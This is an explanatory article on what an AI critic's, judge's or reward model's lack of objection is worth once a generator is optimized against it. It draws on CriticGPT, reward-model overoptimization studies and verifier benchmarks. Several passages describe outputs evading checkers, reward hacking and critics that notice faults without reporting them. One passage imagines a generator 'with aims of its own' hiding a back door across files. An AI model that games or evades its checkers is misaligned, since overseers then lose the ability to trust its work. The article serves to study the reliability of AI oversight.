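# What a critic's silence is worth after a model has been optimized against it

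## What it means when a critic raises no objection

People cannot read everything that large language models write, so developers use other models to check it. The model being checked is the *generator*, and there are several kinds of checker. A *critic* takes a question and an answer and points out faults in the answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes one built at OpenAI that quotes stretches of code and comments on each. A *judge* accepts or rejects the answer. A *reward model* gives a score that estimates how much people would like the answer, which it has learned to do from human comparisons. Researchers in mathematics and coding also use *verifier* to mean either a judge or an ordinary program that compares an answer with a key or runs tests.

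Developers may then select the answers the critic approves, revise the ones it objects to, or train the generator on its verdicts. Each of these is a way of *optimizing against* the critic, and afterwards the critic usually objects less. The faults may be gone, or the outputs may now contain the kind of fault that the critic misses.

The same analysis applies to a critic's silence, a judge's acceptance and a reward model's high score, despite some differences between them, because in each case the checker could have flagged the output and did not. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely the checker is to pass a correct output than a flawed one.

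- A score has no natural zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had to recentre their reward models before they could compare them. A "high" score therefore depends on a threshold that somebody chose.
- A critic's silence depends on how serious a fault must be before the critic mentions it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an OpenAI code reviewer that developers can set anywhere from "only the most certain and critical faults" to "as many findings as possible".
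- An overseer can look up an objection and see whether it holds. Silence offers nothing to look up.

"Correct" also needs to be defined first. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that whether a right answer reached by bad reasoning is correct depends on whether the definition covers the reasoning or only the answer.

### The arithmetic of silence

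Three numbers determine what a critic's silence is worth. The prior accuracy *a* is the share of all outputs that are correct. The false alarm rate *f* is the share of correct outputs to which the critic objects. The miss rate *m* is the share of flawed outputs to which it does not object.

"False positive" has two opposite meanings in this literature. People who write about critics and code reviewers use it for an invented fault, as one reader does in a comment about an AI code reviewer on LWN (2026), a Linux news site. McAleese and colleagues call such faults "hallucinated bugs". People who write about verifiers use "false positive" for a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

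| What happens | Plain name | Critique literature | Verifier literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic objects to a correct output | false alarm | false positive | false negative |
| The critic is silent on a flawed output | miss | false negative | false positive |

Now take 1,000 outputs, with *a* = 0.6, *f* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.2. Of the 600 correct outputs, the critic is silent on 540. Of the 400 flawed ones, it is silent on 80. So it is silent on 620 in all, or 62%, and 540 of those 620 are correct, or 87%. In general, Bayes' rule gives

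$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{a(1-f)}{a(1-f) + (1-a)m}.$$

The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that an output is correct start at 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. Silence multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio* (1 − *f*)/*m*, here 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, giving 6.75 to 1, or 87% again. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly silence indicates that an output is correct, separately from how good the generator was to begin with.

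The miss rate affects this ratio far more than the false alarm rate does. Removing every false alarm would raise the ratio only from 4.5 to 5, while halving the miss rate would double it to 9. But users care a great deal about false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall (the share of real faults that the reviewer finds) so that developers would trust its comments and keep it switched on. For checks that run while a model is in training, they want the reverse and tolerate over-sensitivity. In an invented example, a cautious critic with *f* = 0.02 and *m* = 0.4 has a ratio of about 2.5, while an over-sensitive one with *f* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.05 has a ratio of 14, so the over-sensitive critic's silence is worth much more despite its extra false alarms.

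Suppose the developer now optimizes against the original critic, and the silence rate rises from 62% to 86%. Several things could have caused this. The false alarm rate stays at 0.1 in every row below.

| | *a* | *m* | Silence rate | Correct among silent outputs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 0.60 | 0.20 | 62% | 87% | 4.5 |
| Only the miss rate rose | 0.60 | 0.80 | 86% | 63% | 1.1 |
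| Only accuracy rose | 0.94 | 0.20 | 86% | nearly 99% | 4.5 |
| Both rose | 0.80 | 0.70 | 86% | 84% | 1.3 |

In the second row, the generator is no better than before, and an output that passes the critic is barely more likely to be correct than the 60% an overseer would have assumed without a critic. In the third row, the faults really are gone. In the last row, the generator improved from 60% to 80% correct, yet an output that passes the critic is slightly less likely to be correct than one that passed before. A fall in false alarms alone could not have produced the rise in the silence rate, which would reach only 68% even at *f* = 0.

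An overseer cannot distinguish these rows by their silence rate. The silence rate equals *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*m*, the formula Zhou (2026) uses for a judge's acceptance rate in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Even if *f* is known, this is one equation with two unknowns, *a* and *m*. Before optimization, the silence rate of 62% is close to the true accuracy of 60% only because the 80 misses and the 60 false alarms nearly cancel. An overseer could learn very little about *m* from this agreement, and would be wrong to take it as a sign that the critic is reliable.

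A real figure has the same ambiguity. Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding system. Its silence on the other 64% is consistent with a strong generator and a sharp reviewer, but also with a weaker generator and a weaker reviewer. They have other evidence that the reviewer helps, including fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix, and they warn teams against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

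At *m* = 0.9 the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so silence is not evidence either way. Above that, silence counts against the output, because the critic objects less often to flawed work than to correct work. The same threshold appears in the theory of training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the verifier as a noisy channel that is informative in the useful direction only if its two error rates sum to less than 1. Gupta and Joshi explain that, if errors depend only on whether the output is correct, the training signal shrinks by the factor 1 − *f* − *m*. One analysis in their survey predicts that learning stops when this factor reaches zero and that the generator gets worse when it is negative. In the example, raising only the miss rate lowers the factor from 0.7 to 0.1, by which point the critic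 has lost most of its use both as evidence and as a training signal.

The critic's miss rate, *m*, can change even if the critic doesn't, because *m* is an average over the flawed outputs the generator produces. If the critic missed faults at random, *m* would stay the same. But real checkers make systematic errors that depend on features such as format or phrasing, and a generator can come to produce those features more often. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a set of controlled training experiments, concludes that, for this reason, overall error rates are poor predictors of how training will go. *m* can also change without any optimization. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose miss rate rose from 32% to 83% as the generators it checked got stronger. A miss rate measured before optimization may therefore not apply to later outputs, and an overseer needs a new one, for instance from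 a *held-out check*, a test of correctness that nobody used to select or revise the outputs or to train the generator.

### Selection, training and revision

A critic's output can reach the generator's work by three routes. None of them needs an intention to deceive.

**Selection** leaves the generator unchanged. In *best-of-n* sampling, the developer draws *n* outputs for one prompt and keeps the one that the critic or reward model rates highest. A simpler filter discards any output the critic objects to. In the example, this filter raises the share of correct outputs from 60% to 87%. The critic raised no objection to anything that remains, right or wrong, so if it gives the same verdict each time, running it again adds no information. An overseer who treated the second silence as new evidence would count one observation twice and wrongly conclude that 97% of the set is correct.

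Repeated drawing does more damage on hard questions. If the generator is right one time in twenty, a developer who draws until the critic is silent will stop after about four tries on average, with an answer that is correct 19% of the time. The clean record (a set of outputs on which the critic was silent) now includes the hard questions, and nothing in the record identifies them. The flawed answers that survive are the ones the critic misses, even if nobody has tried to fool it. Selection that continues past the point where true quality stops rising is called *overoptimization*, which Gao and colleagues measured.

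**Training** changes the generator itself, and developers do it in a few ways.

- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) begins with people comparing outputs. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the generator then practises on prompts while each update makes high-scoring outputs likelier. Developers often add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes this as tilting the model's outputs towards the learned reward, which raises quality if the reward matches true quality and can magnify the mismatch if it does not.
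- *Reinforcement learning on a critic's signal* takes the reward straight from a critic, a judge or a program. In one common version the generator writes a group of responses to a prompt, the verifier marks each 1 or 0, and the update favours the responses that beat the group's average.
- *Preference training*, usually by *direct preference optimization* (DPO), works from pairs of outputs. It makes the preferred output of each pair likelier relative to the other, without a separate reward model. The preferences can come from a judge: Zhou had a model judge its own answers and then trained it to favour the accepted ones over the rejected ones.

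All three methods pass on the checker's preference but no information about whether it was right. In the example, 80 of the 620 outputs that drew no objection are flawed, and an update based only on the verdict rewards them just as much as the 540 correct ones. Suppose many of the 80 end with a confident line about having double-checked the result, and that this line tends to make the critic less likely to object. If writing the line is easier than getting the answer right, training will make the line more common.

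In a *revision loop*, the generator or a human author revises one output in response to the critic's comments, and the critic reads it again, often until it has no more objections. Fixing a fault removes the objection, but so does making a false claim vaguer or deleting the step that revealed the error. A change that removes the objection but leaves the fault is an *evasion*. An author who sincerely wants to satisfy the critic can make one without noticing.

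A flawed output can eventually get past a critic even if the revisions change nothing. Suppose the critic misses a given fault 20% of the time, independently on each reading, and the loop stops the first time it raises no objection. Within five readings, a flawed output has a 67% chance of getting through (1 − 0.8⁵), while a correct one is almost certain to. The likelihood ratio of the final silence is then about 1.5, although the ratio for a single reading is still 4.5. Real readings are not fully independent, so the figure is only a rough guide, but an overseer who is told "the reviewer approved it" should ask how many times the reviewer was consulted. False alarms can also do harm. The LWN commenter worried that developers who act on a reviewer's mistaken comments could introduce new bugs.

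Some generators might one day evade a critic on purpose, but experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that overoptimization does not require intent. It appeared in models that they considered too weak for deliberate manipulation.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here, the regularity is the link between the critic's silence and the correctness of the model's output.

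Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways in which such a link can fail.

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the measure is the true goal plus some noise, so choosing a high value of the measure also chooses high noise. If a reward model picks the best of a hundred essays, part of the winner's lead is luck. Gao and colleagues show that when quality and noise are normally distributed and vary equally, half of the lead is real. True quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule corrects for it. However, this reassurance depends on the noise having no extreme outliers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the noise has a heavier power-law tail than the goal does, the highest scores can go with *lower*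 true quality.

In the extremal case, optimization pushes outputs into a range where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds. Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model trained on data in which longer answers always did better, so it keeps rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They had seen optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

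In the causal case, two things go together without one causing the other. Careful programmers write correct code and also explain it well, so a critic may learn to object less to well-explained code. Adding a good explanation to a faulty program then removes the objection without fixing the program.

In the adversarial variant, the only one that involves intent, somebody with different goals exploits the measure. For example, a contributor who knows that the reviewer reads each file separately could split a back door across two files. A generator with aims of its own could do the same.

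In *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reader objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional case does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection partly applies to critics too, because the Bayes formula already includes regressional error. That error is why only 87% of the outputs that draw no objection are correct, and an overseer who knows *m* has allowed for it. The other three variants can change *m*. Causal failure requires someone to alter the outputs, so it can arise in training and revision but not when a developer only selects from a fixed batch.

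## CriticGPT: what silence was worth before anyone optimized against the critic

An overseer needs to know what a critic's silence was worth before optimization to tell how much optimization lowers its value. CriticGPT is a useful baseline. OpenAI built it from GPT-4 to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, and was only beginning to bring such critics into its training pipeline when it published *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024).

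### Training on planted bugs

Ordinary code makes poor training material for a critic because nobody has a full list of its faults. A person comparing two critiques may not know whether an obscure complaint is true, or what both critiques missed. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had just caught it in review. One contractor took a function that made *n* separate lists and changed it to make *n* references to a single list, so editing one changed them all. The contractors had access to a critic, and the team asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three tries.

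The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF. Contractors rated several critiques of the altered code from 1 to 7 on whether they caught the planted bug, missed other severe problems, or contained invented problems or nitpicks, and on overall quality. The team trained the reward model on the overall rankings. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. The team suspects this is because contractors agree less about critiques when they have no known bug to check them against.

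### How much it caught

The team tested CriticGPT on planted bugs held back from training and on naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear fault. Contractors from the same pool also wrote their own critiques. They had a median of five years of Python experience, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

On the natural bugs, contractors who did not know who had written what preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63% of the time. On planted bugs they did so more than 80% of the time. (The announcement from OpenAI gives 63% for a different comparison, CriticGPT against ChatGPT. Both figures are right.)

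But people also prefer critiques that are clear or concise, so their preferences don't measure how many bugs a critic catches. The paper gives detection rates only in charts, which suggest that CriticGPT missed very roughly 20% to 30% of the planted bugs. The human reviewers missed many more. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

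CriticGPT invented problems much more often than people working alone did, though less often than ChatGPT. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft invented fewer problems than CriticGPT but more than people working alone. They also wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, and other contractors preferred their critiques 60% of the time. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but more rarely added their own, so they probably tended to overlook the faults it missed.

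These results give only an upper limit on the likelihood ratio for silence, because both test sets contain only faulty code and so cannot be used to measure a false alarm rate. If an overseer is checking for one particular bug and the critic does not mention it, the likelihood ratio in favor of the bug being absent is at most 1/*m*, where *m* is the miss rate. For a miss rate of 20% to 30%, that limit is between 3.3 and 5. A bug that had a 50% chance of being present before the critic's review therefore still has at least a 17% to 23% chance after the silence.

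A human rater's silence doesn't guarantee that an answer is flawless either. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT raised a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without a critique lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, and OpenAI acknowledges that invented problems sometimes mislead raters.

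### Silence depends on a threshold

CriticGPT's makers could adjust how much it complained without retraining it. They used a search that forces the critic to quote a passage of the answer and comment on it. The search samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces another comment from each, for four rounds in all. From the resulting 28 critiques it picks the one with the highest value of

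$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}.$$

The developer chooses λ. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0, and a longer one that adds a doubtful third fault scores 0.7. At λ = 0.1 the short critique wins by 1.2 to 1.0, and at λ = 0.5 the long one wins by 2.2 to 2.0. The critic and the code are the same, but the developer hears about the third fault only at λ = 0.5. The team tried four settings, which gave two, three, four and five comments on average. At higher settings the critic caught more bugs but also invented more, and the team did not know which balance would be best for training.

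In this mode, the search forces CriticGPT to raise at least one objection to every answer. To get a verdict of "clean", a developer would have to add a rule, such as ignoring comments below some severity, and the same code could then be clean under one rule but not another.

The later OpenAI reviewer can leave no comment at all, and Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for when a comment is worth making. Let *p* be the probability that a finding is correct, *S* the cost it saves if it is, *V* the cost of checking it, and *F* the damage from a false alarm. The expected benefit is *pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*, which is positive only if

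$$p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}.$$

With *V* = 1 and *F* = 2, a fault that would do 10 units of harm is worth mentioning once the reviewer is 25% sure of it, but one that would do 2 units is worth mentioning only at 75%. A reviewer that followed this rule would pass code with a 70% chance of containing the smaller fault.

The prompt and the number of readings also move the threshold, though less visibly. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that model reviewers often reject correct code and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) pools the faults found in repeated independent readings of the same code. It reports diminishing returns, but no point at which new readings stop helping. Any gain in faults found has to be weighed against the false alarms that come with it.

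### Innocent causes of silence

A critic can pass over a fault even if nobody has tried to get anything past it.

**The critic cannot see the fault.** The fault may be too subtle, or may depend on something outside the critic's view. Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer that could read the whole repository and run code caught more critical issues than one that saw only the changed lines. People miss faults too. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people looked for flaws in summaries that other people had written to be misleading. They found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could consult eight model-written critiques.

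**It sees the fault but does not state it.** Saunders and colleagues also tried to measure this. They trained each model to write summaries, to judge whether a summary had any flaw, and to critique it. Because one model learned all of these tasks together, anything it knew when judging should also have been available when critiquing. They then compared the quality of answers obtained in different ways:

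- *Generating*: take one answer from the model.
- *Discriminating*: draw two answers and keep the one that the model judges less likely to be flawed.
- *Critiquing*: draw two answers, have the model critique both, and keep the one with the less severe valid criticism. People decide which criticisms are valid and how severe they are. On artificial tasks a program checks their validity.

If discriminating yields better answers than critiquing, the model's judgement draws on something that its critiques leave out. This was true for summaries, where the gap was about the same for small and large models, and for 3-SAT, a kind of logic puzzle. The gap was reversed for addition and reading-comprehension questions, so how much the critiques leave out depends on the task.

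The gap does not directly count the faults that the model noticed and kept back. A model might recognize the style of a writer whose summaries are often flawed and mark a summary down without finding any flaw in it, which would widen the gap. People who throw out bad criticisms narrow it by giving the model some help with critiquing. The CriticGPT paper also describes separate classifiers trained to tell altered code from unaltered code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time, so a classifier's verdict is not an upper limit on what a critic can find.

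*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and finds information about errors that the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts mistakes into models' reasoning and finds that the models sometimes still reach the correct answer without mentioning the mistake. Both papers study how models handle errors in their own work, so they support the idea that a critic could notice an error without reporting it, but they don't show how often this happens.

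**The critic leaves the fault out as a nitpick.** Contractors were told to favour concise critiques and avoid nitpicks, and CriticGPT's reward model learned from their rankings. Before the search was added, reinforcement learning had made the critic more conservative, so it made fewer spurious claims but also found fewer real faults. McAleese and colleagues report that it learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. An overseer can recover some of these faults by running the critic at a setting that makes it report more problems, but this also raises more false alarms and does little for faults the critic cannot detect.

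### How well current critics detect faults

Results from two 2026 benchmarks differ widely. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested review systems on 174 proposed changes to open-source Python projects, each of which had introduced a known defect. The best systems, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. When one of the best systems doesn't mention a given defect, the odds that the defect is absent rise by a factor of at most about 1.5. For Gemini Code Assist the factor is at most about 1.1, so its silence is almost no evidence that the defect is absent.

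These defects all got past any human review and into the projects' code, so they may be harder to catch than average. But Pereira and colleagues had already used a model to filter out defects that a reviewer could not infer from the code change.

In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models short hardware designs written in Verilog, each with a specification, and asked whether the design was correct or buggy. The benchmark has 114 pairs of one correct and one buggy design, so it gives both error rates needed for the likelihood ratios below.

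| Reviewer | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | about 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 2.2 |

GPT-4.1 rejects more than half of all correct designs, which would make it exhausting to use, but its approval is about as strong evidence that a design is correct as approval from much more accurate reviewers. The ratios are rough. GPT-4.1 missed only two bugs, so a third miss would have cut its ratio to about 16.

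Much of the difference between the two benchmarks probably comes from the task, since a short design with a full specification and a yes-or-no question is easier to judge than a large change to an unfamiliar project. Mahmud also gives a model credit for calling a buggy design buggy for the wrong reason, while Pereira and colleagues give no detection credit to a reviewer that comments on the wrong fault. The scoring difference matters most for weak reviewers. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy designs buggy but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

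A critic can also appear silent because of how a developer records its answer. In one case Gemma 4, a Google model, gave the verdict "correct" and then explained that the design computed the wrong logical function and was buggy. A developer who logged only the verdict would have recorded that the critic found no bug. When Mahmud had models trace the logic and give their reasons before the verdict, these contradictions went away.

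### Code that nobody wrote to satisfy the critic

ChatGPT had not been optimized to get bugs past CriticGPT, so CriticGPT's miss rate on ChatGPT's natural bugs does not apply to code optimized against CriticGPT. That rate may be too low even for ordinary ChatGPT code, because human raters had already caught every natural bug in the test.

The planted bugs are a partial exception, because contractors were supposed to find bugs that a critic sometimes missed. That critic was ChatGPT or an early version of CriticGPT, not the finished critic, and the team did not strictly enforce the requirement. Even this mild pressure made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the researchers to find.

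The source of the bugs affects how many a critic misses, even when no model has been optimized against it. Mahmud had both real bugs, mostly left by code-writing models, and bugs made by changing a single operator for 42 designs. On these, the 12 models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 operator changes. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer found known issues more often in human-written code than in code by Codex, which shares the reviewer's underlying model. They watch for signs that the model is learning to game its own checks and have seen none so far, but they say there is no clean way to measure this directly.

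McAleese and colleagues thought the ideal test would be to train a generator with CriticGPT's help and compare the result, but they judged this too expensive and did not do it. They also did not train critic and generator in competition. In one harder setting, they sampled ChatGPT many times on difficult programming problems and collected pairs of solutions in which one passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors then tried to pick the correct solution with the help of a critique of each. An early version of the critic could not spot the bugs in the failing solutions and gave no significant help, even though nobody had selected those solutions for getting past it. The team suspects an imbalance in computation, because they used many samples to find the solutions but only one for each critique.

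## Choosing the output that a reward model or checker likes best

Selection is the gentlest way to optimize against a critic because it leaves the generator unchanged. But it can still make the critic's approval much weaker evidence, and it can eventually make the outputs worse.

### A reward model in the role of the truth

To find where selection stops helping, an experimenter needs to know the true quality of a very large number of outputs, and human ratings on that scale cost too much. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a reward model as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early work on instruction-following models. They used it to label the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They optimized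 a generator against each proxy, by best-of-*n* or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

They measured the amount of optimization by the *KL distance* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the optimized generator and the original. This is the average, over the optimized generator's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become.

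For best-of-*n* it follows from *n* alone. Rank everything the generator might answer to a prompt by proxy score, and let *u* be the share of answers that score below a given one. That answer wins if the other *n* − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability *u*ⁿ⁻¹, and it could turn up in any of the *n* draws. So best-of-*n* makes it *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives

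$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is 0.19 for *n* = 2, about 5.9 for *n* = 1,000 and about 10 for *n* = 60,000, so each further step costs far more samples than the last. With *d* for the square root of the KL distance, the gold score *R*, measured from the original generator's average, fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

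Each method has its own α and β. Roughly, α determines how fast quality improves at first, and β determines how strong the later decline is. The team chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to *n* = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

According to the first formula, quality peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Doubling *d* quadruples the KL distance, which takes far more samples. If quality peaked at *n* = 20, a developer would have to draw roughly 10,000 samples before the selected outputs were no better than a random one. Overoptimization by selection is therefore slow, and a developer who draws a few dozen samples may never see it.

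As the proxy grew, β fell smoothly under both methods, so the gold score declined less. More training data also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, although proxies of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger generator did not exploit the proxy more. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much stronger generators.

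Reinforcement learning needed far more KL distance than best-of-*n* for the same effect, so KL distance is a poor way to compare them. The two methods look more alike at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model has the same architecture as the proxies. Reward models tend to make correlated errors, so a proxy may track the gold model better than it would track people. The setup also leaves out errors by human raters, who sometimes prefer answers that only look right. For both reasons, the real problem could be worse than the curves show.

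### Why the same score means less on a winner

For a single question, the top-scoring output in a large draw was partly lucky, but its score deserves about as much trust as the same score on an output drawn at random. Suppose that an output's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then an output that scores 3.5 has an expected quality of 1.75, however it was chosen. Because the selection rule used only the scores, an overseer who already knows the output's score learns nothing more about how much of it was luck by finding out that the output won.

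The luck matters because selection makes high scores common. The noise averages zero over random outputs, so a developer who compared scores with true quality on a random sample would find no bias. But the highest-scoring of 100 outputs has an average score of about 3.5 and an average true quality of about 1.8. A developer who trusts its score because scores were right on average in the random sample overestimates its quality by about 1.8 on average.

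The same score does become weaker evidence when questions differ in difficulty and the overseer doesn't know which ones are hard. Suppose half of the questions are easy, so that the generator's answers have an average quality of 2, and half are hard, with an average of 0. Quality and noise vary as before. Now take an answer that scores 3.5:

- If it was a random draw, the question was probably easy (92%), since answers to hard questions seldom score that high. The answer's expected quality is about 2.7.
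- If it was the best of 100, the question was almost certainly hard. The best of 100 answers to an easy question would usually score about 5.5. The expected quality is now 1.75.

The reward model made no new kind of error here, and the generator learned nothing about the reward model. The score stops looking impressive once the overseer accounts for how many answers the developer had to draw to get it.

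A third reason, the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, can make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their gold scores to it, because noise like that in this example could only have slowed the improvement.

### Wrong answers that pass on hard questions

The effect of difficulty is easiest to see with a checker that only accepts or rejects. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this effect in mathematics, where developers often sample many solutions to a problem and train on one that the checker accepts.

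They assume that the checker accepts every right answer, so its false alarm rate is 0. If *a* now stands for the chance that the generator solves one particular problem on one attempt, Bayes' rule gives the share of passing answers that are wrong:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{(1-a)m}{a + (1-a)m}.$$

Suppose a generator solves a problem 1% of the time, and a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and all pass. The other 9,900 are wrong, and 495 of those pass too. So 495 of the 595 passing answers, or 83%, are wrong.

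The checker is fairly good. Its likelihood ratio is 20, and on a problem that the generator solves 60% of the time, only 3% of the answers it passes are wrong. It fails on the hard problem because the generator produces many more wrong answers there for it to miss. This base-rate effect can occur without the generator learning to evade the checker. The generator has not changed, and an overseer who measured the miss rate again on fresh attempts would still find 5%.

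The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so a passing sixteenth attempt is no more likely to be wrong than a passing first attempt on the same problem. More attempts matter because they add answers to harder problems to the accepted set. The problem above has a 12% chance of producing a passing answer within two attempts and a 63% chance within sixteen. Rao and colleagues prove that if a problem's only pass comes on the *N*th attempt, the expected chance that this answer is wrong rises with *N*. In a rougher version of the argument, they estimate such a problem's pass rate as 1/*N*. With a miss rate of 5%, the passing answer would then be wrong about 5% of the time at *N* = 2, 37% at *N* = 8 and 79% at *N* = 16. The estimate assumes that every problem has the same miss rate, which they admit is a simplification.

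They also tested the prediction. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, made up to eight attempts at each problem, and an automatic checker compared its final answers with the answer key. The team grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one accepted and one rejected answer. Three mathematicians with doctorates graded 100 accepted answers from each group without knowing which group an answer came from. Two language models graded 1,000 from each. The percentages below are shares of *accepted* answers that the grader found wrong, not miss rates.

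| Attempts needed | Mathematicians | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 answers in each group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be chance. The language models found the same trend, but the DeepSeek model found roughly half as many wrong answers as the mathematicians did, and Qwen2.5-72B found roughly a quarter as many. A developer who used either model to audit the checker would have trusted the checker far too much.

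Many of these "wrong" answers may have had the right final number. The checker looked only at that number, while the language-model graders had instructions to fail any solution with unsound reasoning, and the mathematicians probably applied a similar standard. In one example from the paper, a model in Meta's Llama family was solving a problem about the decimal part of √2. Its solution broke down into strings of unrelated words, then gave 2.414 as the answer. Accepting it would have been correct if only the answer mattered. The 28% in the easiest group therefore reflects what the checker looks at more than the effect of repeated attempts.

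A second test avoids this ambiguity. The team replaced a fifth of the answers in the key with "0" and measured how often the search found an answer that matched the false key. This happened 4.3% of the time with two attempts per problem and 28.1% of the time with sixteen. The longer search was better at finding right answers, but it was also much better at finding the checker's mistakes.

It is less clear how much the false passes harm a model trained on them. Llama 3.1 8B averaged slightly lower on mathematics benchmarks after training on the results of sixteen attempts than on the results of two (20.7 against 21.7). Qwen3-4B averaged slightly higher with sixteen than with two (57.8 against 56.7).

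### Running a program or judging it by its looks

If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, a longer search can only help. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) compared such a checker with a learned one on the same tasks. Each task had a hidden program made of four operations on integers, such as "add 1" or "square", chosen from a set of six. A candidate program's true score was the share of eight test inputs on which it gave the right output. One checker computed this score by running the candidate. The other was a simple statistical model that estimated the score from counts of the operations and pairs of neighbouring operations in the program. It was trained on 1,000 scored programs per task and never ran any programs itself.

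A random candidate had an average true score of 0.079. When the team selected candidates by running the programs, the winner's true score rose steadily to 0.831 at *n* = 2,048. When they selected with the learned checker, the winner's true score peaked near *n* = 512 and then fell to 0.104 at *n* = 2,048, while the score the checker gave the winner kept rising. Gao and colleagues found the same curve, but here the gold standard is indisputable because running a program shows whether its output is right.

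Reddy M and Karmakar acknowledge that the setup is very artificial. There are only about 46,000 candidate programs, and they made the learned checker shallow on purpose. They also write that optimization pressure "inverts" such a checker, but this overstates their results, since 0.104 is still a little better than a random pick.

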